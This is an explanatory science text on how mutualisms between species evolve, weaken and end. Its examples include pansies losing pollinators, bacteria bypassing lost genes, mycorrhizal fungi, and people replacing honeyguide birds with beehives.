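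*Rapid adaptation of Viola arvensis to pollinator declines* (Kelly, 2024) considers other explanations for the smaller flowers. Chance could have changed the plants' traits if the populations had crashed, but three of the four had lost no genetic diversity by the measure used, and all four changed in the same direction. Inbreeding can also shrink flowers directly, but the team estimated that this effect was much smaller than the change it observed, so natural selection is the best remaining explanation.

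The cause of that selection is less certain. The argument that pollinator decline drove it relies on reports of insect decline elsewhere in Europe, including a loss of over 75% of flying insect biomass from protected areas in Germany. Cheptou, Imbert and Thomann (2022), in *Resurrection ecology in Viola arvensis*, found a similar rise in the selfing rate in Burgundy, from 0.68 in 1991 to 0.86 in 2012. But their conclusion, quoted in Botany One's *Pansies undergo high speed evolution when pollinators disappear*, begins by assuming that pollinator decline was the cause.

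The pansies also changed for a different reason than the monkeyflowers. Pansy flowers that fertilised themselves set as many seeds as flowers open to pollinators, so the plants were not short of seed. The insects' contribution was pollen from other plants. If fewer insects come, a large flower full of nectar receives less of that pollen and exports less of its own, but still takes as many resources to make. Selection would then favour smaller flowers even without a rise in selfing, which may be why they evolved at Crouy too.

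In a follow-up study, Acoca-Pidolle and colleagues tested whether the pansies had also reduced their pollen production. They counted pollen and ovules in 400 plants and found no overall change since the first samples. All the populations made between 44 and 49 pollen grains per ovule. The pansies now use fewer resources to attract insects but no fewer to make pollen, perhaps because genes that reduce pollen in selfing species often reduce ovules as well.

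Less nectar could reduce the number of insects further, as in the plant–pollinator model described earlier, but nobody has shown that the pansies have had this effect. Not all plants respond this way. Kelly cites a study in which some populations of morning glory evolved larger flowers and put more resources into rewards over nine years.

### Pollen on the wind

Wind pollination requires a different kind of flower. Petals are small or absent, and nectar and scent serve little purpose. The anthers often hang on long stalks that shake in the breeze, and the stigmas are large or feathery, which helps them catch passing grains. The pollen is light, and its smooth, dry surface keeps it from clumping.

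A wind-pollinated plant puts fewer resources into attracting animals but usually has to make a great deal of pollen, because most of it lands in the wrong place. Wind also works poorly in dense vegetation, in rain, or when the nearest plant of the same species is far away. *Mutualisms drive plant trait evolution beyond interaction-related traits* (Burin, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) notes that plants lacking pollinators on islands or in newly occupied places have repeatedly evolved automatic selfing. This may be partly because a lone plant on an island can reproduce by selfing but not by releasing pollen over the sea.

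The rule for selfing does not apply to wind pollination. A wind-pollinated seed still has two parents, so the plant gains no extra gene copies to make up for poor pollination. It benefits from the switch only if wind pollination, together with the resources it no longer puts into nectar and petals, is worth more to it than pollination by animals. This can happen when pollinators become scarce or when the plants move into open, windy places.

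In a 2002 review, Culley, Weller and Sakai described wind pollination as evolving mostly from animal pollination, in places where animals had become less effective pollinators. They also discussed plants that use both insects and wind. These plants may be shifting to wind alone, or the mixture may last because it protects them when either fails.

Flowering plants have switched from animal to wind pollination dozens of times. Linder counted at least 65 origins of wind pollination in 1998. In 2023, Stephens and colleagues reconstructed pollination on a family tree and found at least 42, with few returns to animals. The two figures are compatible, because the tree included only about 1,160 of roughly 300,000 flowering plant species and would miss origins within thinly sampled groups.

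### Whether selfing shortens a lineage's life

Selfing can give a plant seeds immediately, but the loss of genes from other plants may cause harm much later. In the 1950s, the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins argued that selfing was an evolutionary dead end. He thought selfing lineages arise often but have too little genetic variety to adapt when conditions change.

After only nine generations of the monkeyflower experiment, the populations without bees had 13% and 24% less genetic diversity than those with bees. They averaged more than 800 adults each, but their genes had changed as much as chance alone would change them in populations of only 43 and 13 plants. Busch and colleagues attribute this largely to natural selection. Selfing plants don't exchange genes, so when a family line with a useful mutation takes over, its other genes spread too, and the variety in competing lines is lost.

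The field pansies seem to have avoided a loss of genetic diversity so far. *Evolutionary Footprint*, a 2026 paper, reports no significant reduction in their overall diversity over at most 30 generations. They still outcross about a fifth of their seeds, whereas the monkeyflowers without bees could not outcross at all and came from only three pairs of parent plants. A little outcrossing may be enough to delay the loss.

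Goldberg and colleagues (2010) used evolutionary trees to compare species in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and tobacco. They found that self-incompatible lineages, which reject their own pollen, diversified faster than those that accept it. The self-accepting lineages formed new species more often but also went extinct more often. To take invented rates, a group that forms 0.5 new species per lineage every million years and loses 0.6 will shrink on its own. It can still contain many species if outcrossing lineages keep joining it by losing their self-incompatibility.

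Igic and Busch (2013) pointed out that the dead-end idea combines two independent claims, that selfing lineages cannot return to outcrossing and that they die out faster than they form new species. The nightshade study also compared species by whether they can self, not by how much they do. The yellow monkeyflower can self but mostly outcrosses, so extra extinction among species that can self might have causes other than selfing. Rabosky and Goldberg later showed that this kind of statistical model can link a trait to diversification even when the trait has no effect.

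Returning to outcrossing may be difficult even for a plant that keeps the necessary genes. In a population where every plant selfs, almost no other plant receives a rare outcrosser's pollen. The outcrosser passes on p sets of genes per ovule, compared with 2(1 − d) for its neighbours, where p is the share of its ovules that are pollinated and d is the fitness lost through inbreeding. It therefore spreads only if d is above 1 − p/2. Generations of selfing make this less likely because they tend to remove the worst harmful mutations, which lowers d. Small flowers also make it less likely by keeping p low.

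Selfing populations may also have little genetic variation left for selection to act on. *Weak response to selection on stigma-anther distance in a primarily selfing population* describes a population of California monkeyflowers with 33% less genetic variation than a more outcrossing population. The distance between anther and stigma responded only weakly to five generations of artificial selection. The study covers one selfing population, and a weak response over five generations does not show that a return to outcrossing is impossible over thousands.

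Selfing can also harm a population long before it runs short of genetic variety. Cheptou asked in a 2019 review whether the evolution of selfing rescues populations or raises their risk of extinction, and the rule derived above allows for either. Suppose pollinators fertilise 40% of ovules. If d is 0.5, a population that changes to selfing goes from 0.4 successful offspring per ovule to 0.5, which might save it. If d is 0.7, selfing still spreads because each selfing plant passes on more of its genes, but the population drops to 0.3 successful offspring per ovule, a quarter fewer than it had with the failing pollinators.

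## Whether a dependent organism can become independent again

An organism that has lost an ability its partner made unnecessary cannot simply regain it when the partner fails. Bullhorn acacias, for instance, no longer make the chemical defences that would protect them without ants. Yet some bacteria have regained their independence within six weeks. The chances of recovery seem to depend on how much an organism has lost and whether another of its genes can take over the lost function.

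### Why lost genes are hard to regain

A mutation that disables a gene can spread once a partner supplies what the gene used to provide. One such mutation may be easy to reverse, but selection no longer protects the gene from further damage, nor does it protect other genes that are useful only in combination with it. Suppose an organism makes a vitamin in five steps, with one gene for each. Once one gene breaks, the other four are useless, and eventually all five may contain several faults or be missing. Repairing one fault then brings no benefit while the others remain, so selection cannot favour the repairs one at a time.

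Losing a gene can also be an advantage in itself. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) proposes this to explain why some free-living ocean bacteria have so few genes. The name refers to the queen of spades, which players try to avoid in the card game Hearts. The paper's main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium that dominates the nutrient-poor waters of the tropics. It has no gene for catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme that destroys toxic hydrogen peroxide. The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities* (Kazamia, Helliwell and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that losing the enzyme reduces the cell's iron requirement by 0.2%. Nearby bacteria that still make the enzyme remove hydrogen peroxide from the water, which protects *Prochlorococcus* too.

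The advantage of losing such a gene depends on how many neighbours still have it. As more cells lose it, the shared product becomes scarcer, until losing the gene would harm a cell more than it helps. According to *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, this guarantees that some members of the community keep the function. The others can survive without the gene only while those members are present.

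Neighbours may often release too little of a nutrient to support a dependent organism. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* describes an experiment that followed single cells of *E. coli*, some of which could not make an amino acid. These cells grew poorly beside ordinary ones, which leaked little of the amino acid, and grew even worse in clusters, where they used up the little available. They had an advantage only when the researchers added the amino acid or when leakage exceeded a threshold. Kazamia and colleagues point out that the Black Queen hypothesis applies to leaky functions under severe scarcity, whereas organisms in experiments have lost functions when nutrients were plentiful.

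### An alga that became dependent in the laboratory

One of those experiments involved vitamin B12, which only bacteria and similar microbes can make. More than half of surveyed algal species need it. Algae use it mainly to make the amino acid methionine, and either of two enzymes can do this job. METH works only with B12, while METE works without it but less efficiently. Algae that need B12 have only METH. These species are scattered across the family tree, often beside close relatives that do not need the vitamin, which suggests that algae have lost METE many times.

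Helliwell, Collins and colleagues reproduced such a loss in *Fundamental shift in vitamin B12 eco-physiology of a model alga* (2014). They grew *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a green alga with both enzymes, in a medium with more than 100 times as much B12 as seawater. In fewer than 500 generations, a mutant arose that could not live without the vitamin. According to Plantae's *Overcoming Algal Vitamin B12 Auxotrophy by Experimental Evolution* (2020), part of a transposon (a stretch of DNA that can move around the genome) had inserted into the mutant's METE gene.

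The alga had no partner when it came to depend on B12, which researchers supplied, but bacteria could later take over the supply. Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the onset of B12-based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, kept the mutant alive with several B12-producing bacteria, including a strain of *E. coli* engineered for the purpose. It grew more slowly with them than the original alga did.

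Researchers also grew the mutant for ten months with plenty of B12, with very little, or with only a B12-producing bacterium to supply it. The algae grown with little B12 or with the bacterium became better at surviving a shortage, and those grown with the bacterium also used the vitamin more efficiently. All the changes reported in Plantae helped the alga cope with its dependence, and none restored its ability to make methionine without B12.

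Kazamia and colleagues suggest that many partnerships between algae and bacteria began this way. An alga first takes up B12 that happens to be available, then loses METE, and only afterwards evolves to feed the bacteria that supply the vitamin. If they are right, an organism can come to depend on a partner before the two are mutualists.

### Fungi that lost the enzymes for digesting wood and litter

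Ectomycorrhizal fungi, which get sugar from living partners such as pines and many other trees, descend from saprotrophic fungi that fed on dead wood and leaves. In 2000, Hibbett, Gilbert and Donoghue reconstructed the history of mushroom-forming fungi from a family tree and concluded that several lineages had returned to living without a partner. If they were right, this dependence would be fairly easy to reverse.

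Family trees alone are weak evidence of whether dependent organisms have become independent again. If three groups of mycorrhizal fungi are scattered among free-living relatives, the partnership may have arisen three times, or once in a common ancestor, with the free-living groups returning to independence later. The choice between these histories depends on how easily the reconstruction lets fungi enter and leave partnerships.

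Genomes provide separate evidence of many origins. *Large-scale genome sequencing of mycorrhizal fungi provides insights into the early evolution* compared 62 mycorrhizal fungi with 73 others and estimates that ectomycorrhizal partnerships arose perhaps 80 or more times. Fungi that entered these partnerships lost many of the enzymes that break down cellulose, lignin and other parts of plant cell walls. Kuo, Kohler and colleagues (2014) note in *Expanding genomics of mycorrhizal symbiosis* that the genome of *Laccaria bicolor*, one of the first mycorrhizal fungi sequenced, had already revealed the same kind of loss.

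In *The Irreversible Loss of a Decomposition Pathway Marks the Single Origin*, Wolfe, Tulloss and Pringle (2012) studied *Amanita*, a genus that includes the fly agaric and has both free-living and mycorrhizal species. They found that the partnership evolved once in the genus, together with the loss of two genes for digesting cellulose. A fungus that leaves its tree needs another source of carbon, most obviously dead plant matter, so these losses remove the most likely route back to independence. "Irreversible" is a strong word for evidence from one genus, though, since a lineage might acquire new genes or find other food.

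*Ectomycorrhizal fungi decompose soil organic matter using oxidative mechanisms* reports that these fungi can still attack dead matter with chemistry adapted from their saprotrophic ancestors. *Paxillus involutus*, for example, breaks down litter in much the same way as its wood-rotting relatives and takes up the nitrogen it releases. But *The ectomycorrhizal fungus Paxillus involutus converts organic matter in plant litter* found that it did not absorb the sugars. It has no gene for an enzyme needed to finish digesting cellulose, and it began to oxidise cellulose only when the researchers added glucose. The fungus can therefore still get nitrogen from litter, which is useful in a partnership with a tree, but it has lost the part of the process that would let it feed itself.

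### How leaving can become permanent too

When an organism leaves a partnership, the genes it would need to return also decay. Delaux and colleagues found that when plants in the cabbage order lost their partnership with AM fungi, they also lost many of the genes that plants use to host them. Cabbages growing in phosphorus-poor soil would have to regain many of those genes before they could exchange nutrients with AM fungi again.

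Plants that no longer partner with arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungi keep different shares of the genes for that symbiosis, depending on how they live now. Photosynthetic plants of the heather family, which partner with a different kind of fungus, had about 45% of the symbiosis genes that Montero and colleagues looked for. Some of these genes may be useful in both partnerships. Two plants of the same family that take their carbon from fungi had only 18% and 21%. Parasitic plants of the broomrape family lacked most of the genes but kept a few, including two that plants use to make fats for AM fungi.

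These losses suggest that plants can return to AM fungi only for a limited time after abandoning them. In Werner and colleagues' reconstruction, plants with neither the fungi nor an alternative often regained the fungi, which is consistent with a time limit if they did so soon enough.

### Bacteria that recovered a missing ability

*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes the clearest return to independence. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues used two strains of *E. coli*, each with one gene deleted. One strain lacked *ilvA* and could not make the amino acid isoleucine, and the other lacked *metA* and could not make methionine. In a medium containing neither amino acid, each strain survived on what the other released.

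The team grew the pair in small wells and moved a twentieth of each culture into fresh medium every 48 hours. After three rounds without stress, it divided the cultures among three conditions, with 48 populations in each. One medium contained 3% salt, another the toxic pollutant p-nitrophenol, and the third had no added stress. The whole experiment lasted 20 rounds, or about 80 generations. For comparison, the team put ordinary *E. coli*, which can make both amino acids, through the same treatments.

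Without stress, both strains persisted at steady numbers. Under stress from salt or p-nitrophenol, the paired populations shrank by orders of magnitude, while ordinary *E. coli* did not decline towards extinction. Most of the paired populations then recovered, 37 of 48 in salt and 41 of 48 in p-nitrophenol. Recovery typically began after eight rounds in salt and six in p-nitrophenol.

In every recovered population, only the strain that lacked *ilvA* survived, and genetic tests no longer detected its partner. The survivors grew in a medium without isoleucine, although they had not regained *ilvA*. Changes in other genes let them make isoleucine without it.

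### How the bacteria bypassed the missing gene

The enzyme that *ilvA* encodes makes 2-oxobutanoate, which other enzymes turn into isoleucine. The strain still had those other enzymes, so it needed only a new source of 2-oxobutanoate.

In salt, the most common mutations were in *metB*. This gene's enzyme normally uses the amino acid cysteine to help make methionine, but when cysteine is scarce, it produces 2-oxobutanoate instead. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues propose that the mutations strengthened this side reaction enough to replace *ilvA*. The bypass therefore uses part of the pathway for making methionine, the amino acid that the strain had been supplying to its partner.

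Mutations in two other genes, *cysE* and *metC*, may have had the same effect by reducing cysteine in the cell. Fourteen of the 15 salt-treated populations that the team sequenced had a mutation in one of the three genes, and none had mutations in more than one, as expected if a mutation in any one of them was enough. In p-nitrophenol, 14 of 15 populations had mutations in *leuA*, which normally helps make leucine but may also produce compounds needed for isoleucine.

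To check that these mutations restored growth, the team isolated bacteria with only one mutation each. One *metB* mutation brought growth without isoleucine almost to the level of ordinary *E. coli*, while another helped less. The *leuA* mutations generally had weaker effects. The experiments confirm that the mutations made the bacteria independent, but the proposed chemical explanations have not been confirmed.

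Bacteria that had recovered from either salt or p-nitrophenol stress grew about as well under the other stress as those that had evolved in it, so the survivors had not adapted specifically to either one. The pair was also more sensitive than ordinary *E. coli* to hydrogen peroxide and an antibiotic. Regaining independence was apparently enough for the bacteria to survive the stress.

It is less clear why the partnership made the bacteria so sensitive. Exchanging amino acids may require leakier cell membranes, or stress may reduce how much each strain can supply. But in a separate growth test, adding isoleucine did not make the *ilvA* strain less sensitive to salt, so a shortage of isoleucine cannot be the whole explanation.

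It is also unclear from these results why the same strain always survived. That strain outnumbered its partner by about 2.5 to 1 before the stress, so more of its cells could mutate. There may also be more ways to replace *ilvA* than *metA*. If both strains could easily have bypassed their missing genes, either or both might have survived.

By the definition used here, the surviving strain abandoned its partner, since it now performs the service itself and persists. It did so because the partnership was failing, not because a new supply of isoleucine became available, as in the usual account of substitution. Populations lasted only if a replacement for the partner's service arose in time, and in 18 of the 96 stressed populations none did.

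### Antibiotics and a second pair of bacteria

Pauli, Oña and colleagues (2022), in *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, had found a similar return to independence in bacteria exposed to antibiotics. They used two *E. coli* strains, one unable to make the amino acid tyrosine and the other unable to make tryptophan. The strains had evolved together in an earlier experiment, and each had come to make extra of the amino acid the other needed. The team grew them either as pairs without added amino acids or separately with both amino acids in the medium. They then raised the dose of one of four antibiotics over 15 rounds of growth, with 80 cultures for each combination.

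The pairs died out more often than the strains grown separately. Ampicillin and kanamycin, which kill bacteria, eliminated every pair. Some pairs survived chloramphenicol and tetracycline, which mainly stop bacteria from growing, and the team tested those survivors for independence.

Many of the bacteria that had needed tyrosine could now grow without it. This was much more common among those that had lived with a partner than among those that had received amino acids from the medium. In the pairs treated with tetracycline, the strain that needed tryptophan had disappeared or become too rare to detect. None of 540 colonies of that strain from other cultures had regained the ability to make tryptophan.

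Pauli and colleagues did not identify the mutations responsible. The tyrosine strain may have bypassed its missing gene, or it may have picked up a working copy from its partner. The strain that needed tryptophan may have had no comparable way to regain independence, though this result comes from only one deleted gene and a short experiment.

In both studies, researchers had removed a whole gene, so the damage could not simply be reversed. But they had removed only one gene and left the rest of the pathway intact. A fungus that has lost dozens of enzymes would need many such replacements, and each might bring little benefit until the others were in place.

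### Moving dependence to a new source

Melero-Jiménez and colleagues also grew each strain alone in a medium that contained the amino acids. Unlike the pairs, these populations did not collapse under stress. No mutation spread to all members of any population, and the bypass mutations from the salt experiment did not appear in the populations grown in salt with amino acids, so the bacteria still depended on an outside supply of what they could not make.

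This is what one would expect from selection, because a cell that can make its own isoleucine has little or no advantage over one that can't when isoleucine is freely available. A free supply can therefore end an organism's dependence on a partner without ending its dependence on the nutrient. The engineered yeast given amino acids, for example, no longer needed a partner but still needed the amino acids. The mutant alga went the other way, from depending on a supply in the medium to depending on bacteria.

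The evidence from the bacteria is limited because a mutation with a small advantage could take longer than the eighty generations observed to spread. The antibiotic experiment also suggests that a supply in the medium makes a return to independence less likely but may not prevent it.

An organism that gets its partner's service from a substitute shows 0% dependence on the partner in a removal experiment while the substitute is present. If the substitute later disappears, the organism faces the same problem it would have faced on losing its partner, and the partner may be gone too.

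Partners that have evolved together for long enough may also be unable to make full use of a substitute. When Pauli and colleagues added tryptophan and tyrosine to pairs that had evolved together under antibiotics, the pairs grew no better, whereas pairs assembled from strains that had evolved separately grew much better with the same addition. The strains that had stayed together seem to have become less able to take up amino acids from the medium.

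### Whether weakly dependent partners leave more often

Chomicki and colleagues predicted that organisms that depend little on a partner would return to independence more often than highly dependent ones, and judged that the evidence supports this. Some of that evidence comes from the Hydnophytinae, a group of about 100 species of ant-plants that grow on trees in southeast Asia and Australasia. Each plant forms a hollow, swollen stem where ants can nest, and the ants' droppings fertilise the plant. Some of these plant species house almost any tree-living ant, while others house only one or two ant species.

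Chomicki and Renner reconstructed the group's history and found 12 losses of the partnership (*Partner abundance controls mutualism stability and the pace of morphological change*, 2017). All 12 seem to have occurred in generalists, which accept many kinds of ant, and where ants are scarce. Above about 1,500 metres, the number of ants in the plants falls with altitude and the entrance holes become wider, according to *Adapting to changes in partner abundance* (2017), a statement from LMU Munich.

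The pattern fits the prediction, but a plant that accepts any ant species could still need ants badly. According to the statement from LMU Munich, plants able to colonise high ground cannot have depended entirely on their ants, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement. If specialists live mainly where their ants are common, they may not have had to live without them. The absence of losses among specialists is also stronger evidence if the group has contained many specialist lineages rather than only a few.

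Plants that lost their ants because ants were scarce, rather than because a better source of nutrients was available, may still have gained such a source later. These species still form hollow stems, and *Climate and symbioses with ants modulate leaf/stem scaling in epiphytes* reports that other invertebrates and tree frogs live in them. If the droppings of these new occupants also feed the plant, they partly replace the ants' service. The hollow stems might also make it easier for the plants to take ants back if ants became common again.

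Gutiérrez-Valencia, Chomicki and Renner (2017) found in *Recurrent breakdowns of mutualisms with ants in the neotropical ant-plant genus Cecropia* that *Cecropia* trees of tropical America have also lost their ants repeatedly. These *Azteca* ants defend the trees. In Fisher and colleagues' data on bacteria, hosts depended less on partners that defended them than on partners that fed them. If this difference also holds for trees and ants, repeated losses of a defensive partner are roughly what the prediction implies.

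The *E. coli* strains, however, abandoned their mutualism easily despite being completely dependent on each other. Dependence is measured by how badly an organism does without its partner, which does not show how many genetic changes it would need to become independent. A bacterium missing one gene and a fungus missing dozens of enzymes can both be 100% dependent. The number of changes needed may better predict whether a lineage can become independent.

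### A simulation of hosts that could leave

In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues tested how better alternatives affected populations of small computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for space. Some programs were hosts and others lived inside them as symbionts. Each program earned resources by performing one of nine logical operations, with harder ones earning more. A symbiont helped its host only if both performed the same operation.

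In the standard version, each program could run 16 instructions per time step. A matching symbiont gave up 12 of its own, and the simulation multiplied these by four, so its host ran 64. All hosts began with a simple operation that earned 1 unit. A host that switched to one worth 2 units would earn twice as much each time but run only a quarter as fast. Switching could benefit the host only if the new operation was worth more than 4 units, and such operations were harder to evolve. In 48 of the 50 runs, the hosts kept their original operation and their symbionts.

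When the team doubled the rewards for harder operations, hosts stayed with the original operation in only two of the 50 runs. With still higher rewards, they always moved on. They also tended to move on when symbionts contributed less. When symbionts gave up a quarter of their instructions instead of three-quarters, the partnership kept hosts from moving on in only nine runs.

Hosts had to leave their symbionts only because each host could perform just one operation. When the team removed this limit, hosts kept the original operation, added more profitable ones and kept benefiting from their symbionts. An alternative source of resources ended the partnership only when hosts could not both use it and keep their symbionts.

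Hosts coped with separation much better than symbionts did. When Kelley and colleagues deleted all the symbionts partway through a run, the hosts quickly evolved the ability to perform harder operations. Where the partnership was strong, the symbionts soon lost the ability to spread to new hosts on their own, and they rarely regained it. If their hosts stopped relying on them, they stayed inside without providing any benefit, and the hosts passed them to their offspring. They survived only because carrying them had no penalty for hosts in the simulation. In a living host, selection might have removed them.

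The hosts in the simulation could always survive alone, so it does not test whether a host that has become obligate can leave. Certain ants, termites and beetles that grow fungi for food may be natural examples of hosts that can't. In a 2005 review, Mueller and colleagues counted nine separate origins of fungus farming in these insects and knew of no lineage that had given it up. Nine origins are weak evidence that leaving is impossible, and the count would miss any lineage that lost its crop and then died out.

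## Partnerships that people ended by finding a substitute

People have replaced several services that other species used to provide, some within a single lifetime. Many African honey-hunters have turned to beehives and stopped following the birds that led them to wild honey. Fertiliser now supplies some of the nutrients that crops used to get through root microbes, and tractors and lorries do most of the work that horses once did. These changes are easier to explain than the ancient ones because researchers know what the substitute was and can ask people why they adopted it.

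### The bird that leads people to honey

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax. It approaches a person, chatters, and flies from tree to tree towards a wild bees' nest. The person calms the bees with smoke, opens the nest with an axe and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax and larvae left behind.

A honeyguide's help can greatly increase the honey harvest. *Hunters and Guides* (Gruber, 2018) cites a study in which the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, found an average of 3.3 bee colonies an hour with a bird and 0.5 without one. The nests they found with a bird also held about five times as much energy. Losing the bird would still not threaten their survival, because honey found with its help makes up only about 8–10% of their diet, according to a figure cited in *Mutualism between honeyguides, beekeepers and honey-hunters in southern Tanzania* (Kilawi, 2023).

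The honeyguide gets wax that it could rarely reach alone. Mongabay reports an estimate by the Kenyan researcher Hussein Isack that 96% of bees' nests would be inaccessible to honeyguides without people. But wax only supplements the bird's diet of insects, and *Guides and cheats* describes the partnership as facultative.

People and honeyguides probably once cooperated across much of sub-Saharan Africa. The partnership has disappeared from many places in recent generations, according to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022).

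### From wild nests to hives

The ornithologist Herbert Friedmann gave an early explanation of the decline in 1955. He reported that people in Nairobi saw no reason to risk being stung when they could buy sugar at a shop or take honey from their own hives.

Gruber studied a more recent change in the Adamaoua region of Cameroon. In March 2017, he and a colleague spent four weeks in the field with local beekeepers and herders, hoping that honeyguides would lead them to bee nests. They had only two brief encounters with honeyguides, and neither bird led them to a nest. Wild colonies were still common. On one six-hour walk, the party found seven and took honey from two.

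The men ate wild honey when they were hungry but sold honey from their hives, because traders wanted clean honey and wild honey often contains dirt. Most of the people Gruber spoke to said hives had replaced honey-hunting within the last generation. He concludes that hunting with the birds was still thriving less than 20 years before his study. His evidence is detailed, but it comes from ten participants in and around one village. Deforestation there may also have made the birds scarcer.

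Two larger sets of interviews can be used to compare beekeeping with other causes. For *Honeyguides, honey-hunting, and the current state of human-honeyguide mutualism in northern Malawi* (2024), M'manga interviewed 126 people near two protected areas in 2022. Of these, 67 only hunted honey, seven only kept bees, and 52 did both.

Of the 119 people with honey-hunting experience, 102 said the practice had changed since their childhood. The most common reason they gave was the loss of large trees (36%), followed by the growth of beekeeping (25%), fewer honeyguides (17%), fewer bees (14%) and restricted access to protected areas (8%).

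The respondents blamed past changes in the partnership mainly on the environment, but the 81 of 119 who expected it to end gave different reasons. Beekeeping accounted for 55% of the answers and loss of habitat for only 4%. Most of the other answers concerned young people, who were spending more time in school, losing interest or not learning the skills.

M'manga sought out honey-hunters, so the interviews cannot show what share of the population has stopped hunting. Restrictions on access may also matter more than the 8% suggests. Experienced hunters said that honey-hunting was still profitable only inside the parks and reserves, where it is illegal, and that this discouraged young people from taking it up.

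The strongest evidence for substitution comes from southern Tanzania, where Kilawi interviewed 150 people in 20 villages in late 2022. Of the 122 who kept bees, 112 (92%) said they did not collect wild honey because keeping bees was easier. Only 28 mentioned restricted access to protected areas, and five mentioned a shortage of wild bees. They were explaining their own choice rather than a general trend, although 38 of the 122 still hunted some wild honey.

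Government policy helped make beekeeping the easier choice. Beekeepers in three of the four regions received forest land from the government, and charities supplied some of them with hives. In protected areas, the authorities allowed beekeeping but banned honey-hunting, which made the old partnership riskier.

Less evidence supports sugar as a cause of the decline. An article in The Conversation by members of van der Wal's team lists sugar, beekeeping and schooling among the causes, but sugar was not among the main reasons interviewees gave in Malawi or Tanzania. Gruber argues that hives and the demand for clean honey explain the change in Adamaoua better than modernisation in general.

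### Where people still follow the birds

Some beekeepers in southern Tanzania now follow honeyguides to find hives that are ready to harvest. Those with solid wooden hives own an average of 176, hung in the forest, and bees occupy only some of them. Thirty-two beekeepers told Kilawi about this practice without being asked, so the true number may be higher. About a third of all the beekeepers left empty wax combs for the birds.

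Honeyguides also lead people to hives in Cameroon, but one beekeeper there told Gruber that he had recently ignored a honeyguide because it would only show him his own hives. Beekeepers in his region own an average of 45 hives, so they may find it easier to check the hives themselves. The birds can therefore still be useful after people adopt a substitute, if the substitute gives people something new to search for.

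The partnership also persists where people have few substitutes. For *Understanding the mutualistic interaction between greater honeyguides and four co-existing human cultures*, Laltaika (2021) interviewed 129 people in northern Tanzania and found the partnership thriving among the Hadza and the Ndorobo, who do not keep bees. Damage to the bees' habitat from climate change and grazing seemed to threaten these groups' honey-hunting more than beekeeping did. In Mozambique's remote Niassa Special Reserve, where sugar and other sources of honey are harder to obtain, the birds remain important to people's livelihoods, according to *Mozambique*, a January 2026 news report from allAfrica.

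People may also continue the partnership for enjoyment. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 honey-hunters, 77 of whom had used honeyguides. Only 15% relied significantly on selling honey, and 59% had jobs. Many had learned to hunt as boys while herding cattle and continued in their spare time. The team recruited participants through a radio advertisement, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Beekeeping is uncommon in Eswatini, so the study does not show whether recreational honey-hunting would continue if beekeeping spread.

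### Whether the birds stop guiding

Friedmann argued that honeyguides stop guiding where people no longer respond. One of Gruber's participants similarly described a bird that calls day after day without anyone following and eventually stops calling to people. Gruber's two brief encounters are consistent with this, but they could also mean that there were fewer birds or that those present had found other food.

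Honeyguides probably inherit a basic tendency to guide and improve with experience, according to van der Wal and colleagues. In The Conversation, members of the team wrote that the birds still try to guide people in many places where people no longer know how to respond. The team was testing whether a bird guides less as it ages if nobody follows it.

Reports of birds leading people to hives suggest that guiding can continue after people shift to beekeeping. In Malawi, 75% of M'manga's honey-hunting respondents had been led to hives by birds. A bird can also keep guiding when people don't deliberately reward it. The Hadza often hide or destroy leftover comb to keep the bird hungry, but it can still eat the scraps.

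None of these studies compared honeyguide numbers before and after people stopped following the birds. Honeyguides can live on insects, so losing the partnership need not eliminate them, but it may still reduce their survival or breeding.

People may find it harder than the birds do to resume the partnership. In M'manga's interviews, 76% of honey-hunters had learned their skills from their parents, so these skills could disappear from a community within a generation or two if young people stop learning them.

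### Fertiliser and the microbes it replaced

Fertiliser supplies nitrogen and phosphorus, which many crops otherwise get partly from rhizobia and AM fungi. Factories began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air in 1913, and farmers greatly increased their use of nitrogen fertiliser after the Second World War. Crops could therefore get large amounts of nutrients without supplying carbon to these microbes in return, while people paid for the fertiliser.

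The long-term effect on rhizobia is clearest in an experiment on former farmland in Michigan. In *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists*, Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015) compared rhizobia from unfertilised plots with rhizobia from plots that had received nitrogen for 22 years. They inoculated clover with strains from each under the same conditions. Clover given strains from the fertilised plots produced 17–30% less biomass and contained less chlorophyll.

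The team tested isolated strains, so a shortage of rhizobia in the soil could not have caused the difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of evolution than the later clover study by Bedwell and colleagues, in which the bacteria had become both rarer and less helpful. Neither study shows why the less helpful strains spread.

The main question about AM fungi is whether plant breeders have produced crops that benefit less from them. A breeder who tests plants in rich soil tends to choose those that yield well there, whether or not they would benefit from fungi in poor soil. In *Agriculture and the Disruption of Plant–Microbial Symbiosis* (2020), Porter and Sachs argue that domestication can weaken partnerships with microbes in this way. They add that genes for higher yield may interfere with a partnership, and that harmful mutations can spread along with the genes breeders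 want.

Some comparisons support this argument. Hetrick, Wilson and Cox reported in 1993 that wheat varieties released before 1950 relied more consistently on the fungi than later ones. In 2018, Martín-Robles and colleagues compared 27 crops with their wild relatives, testing 14 of the crops at two levels of phosphorus. On average, the wild plants benefited from the fungi at both levels, but the crops benefited only when phosphorus was scarce. The results varied widely between crops.

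However, Lehmann and colleagues combined the results of studies published between 1981 and 2010 and found that fungi colonised the roots of newer varieties less heavily than those of their ancestors, but that the newer varieties gained more from the fungi.

The measure of benefit may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose an old variety yields 50 units without fungi and 100 with them, while a modern one yields 100 without and 150 with. The fungi add 50 units to each, but dependence, the share of yield lost without fungi, is 50% for the old variety and 33% for the modern one. Breeders can therefore reduce a crop's dependence by making it grow better without fungi, even if the fungi add as much yield as before.

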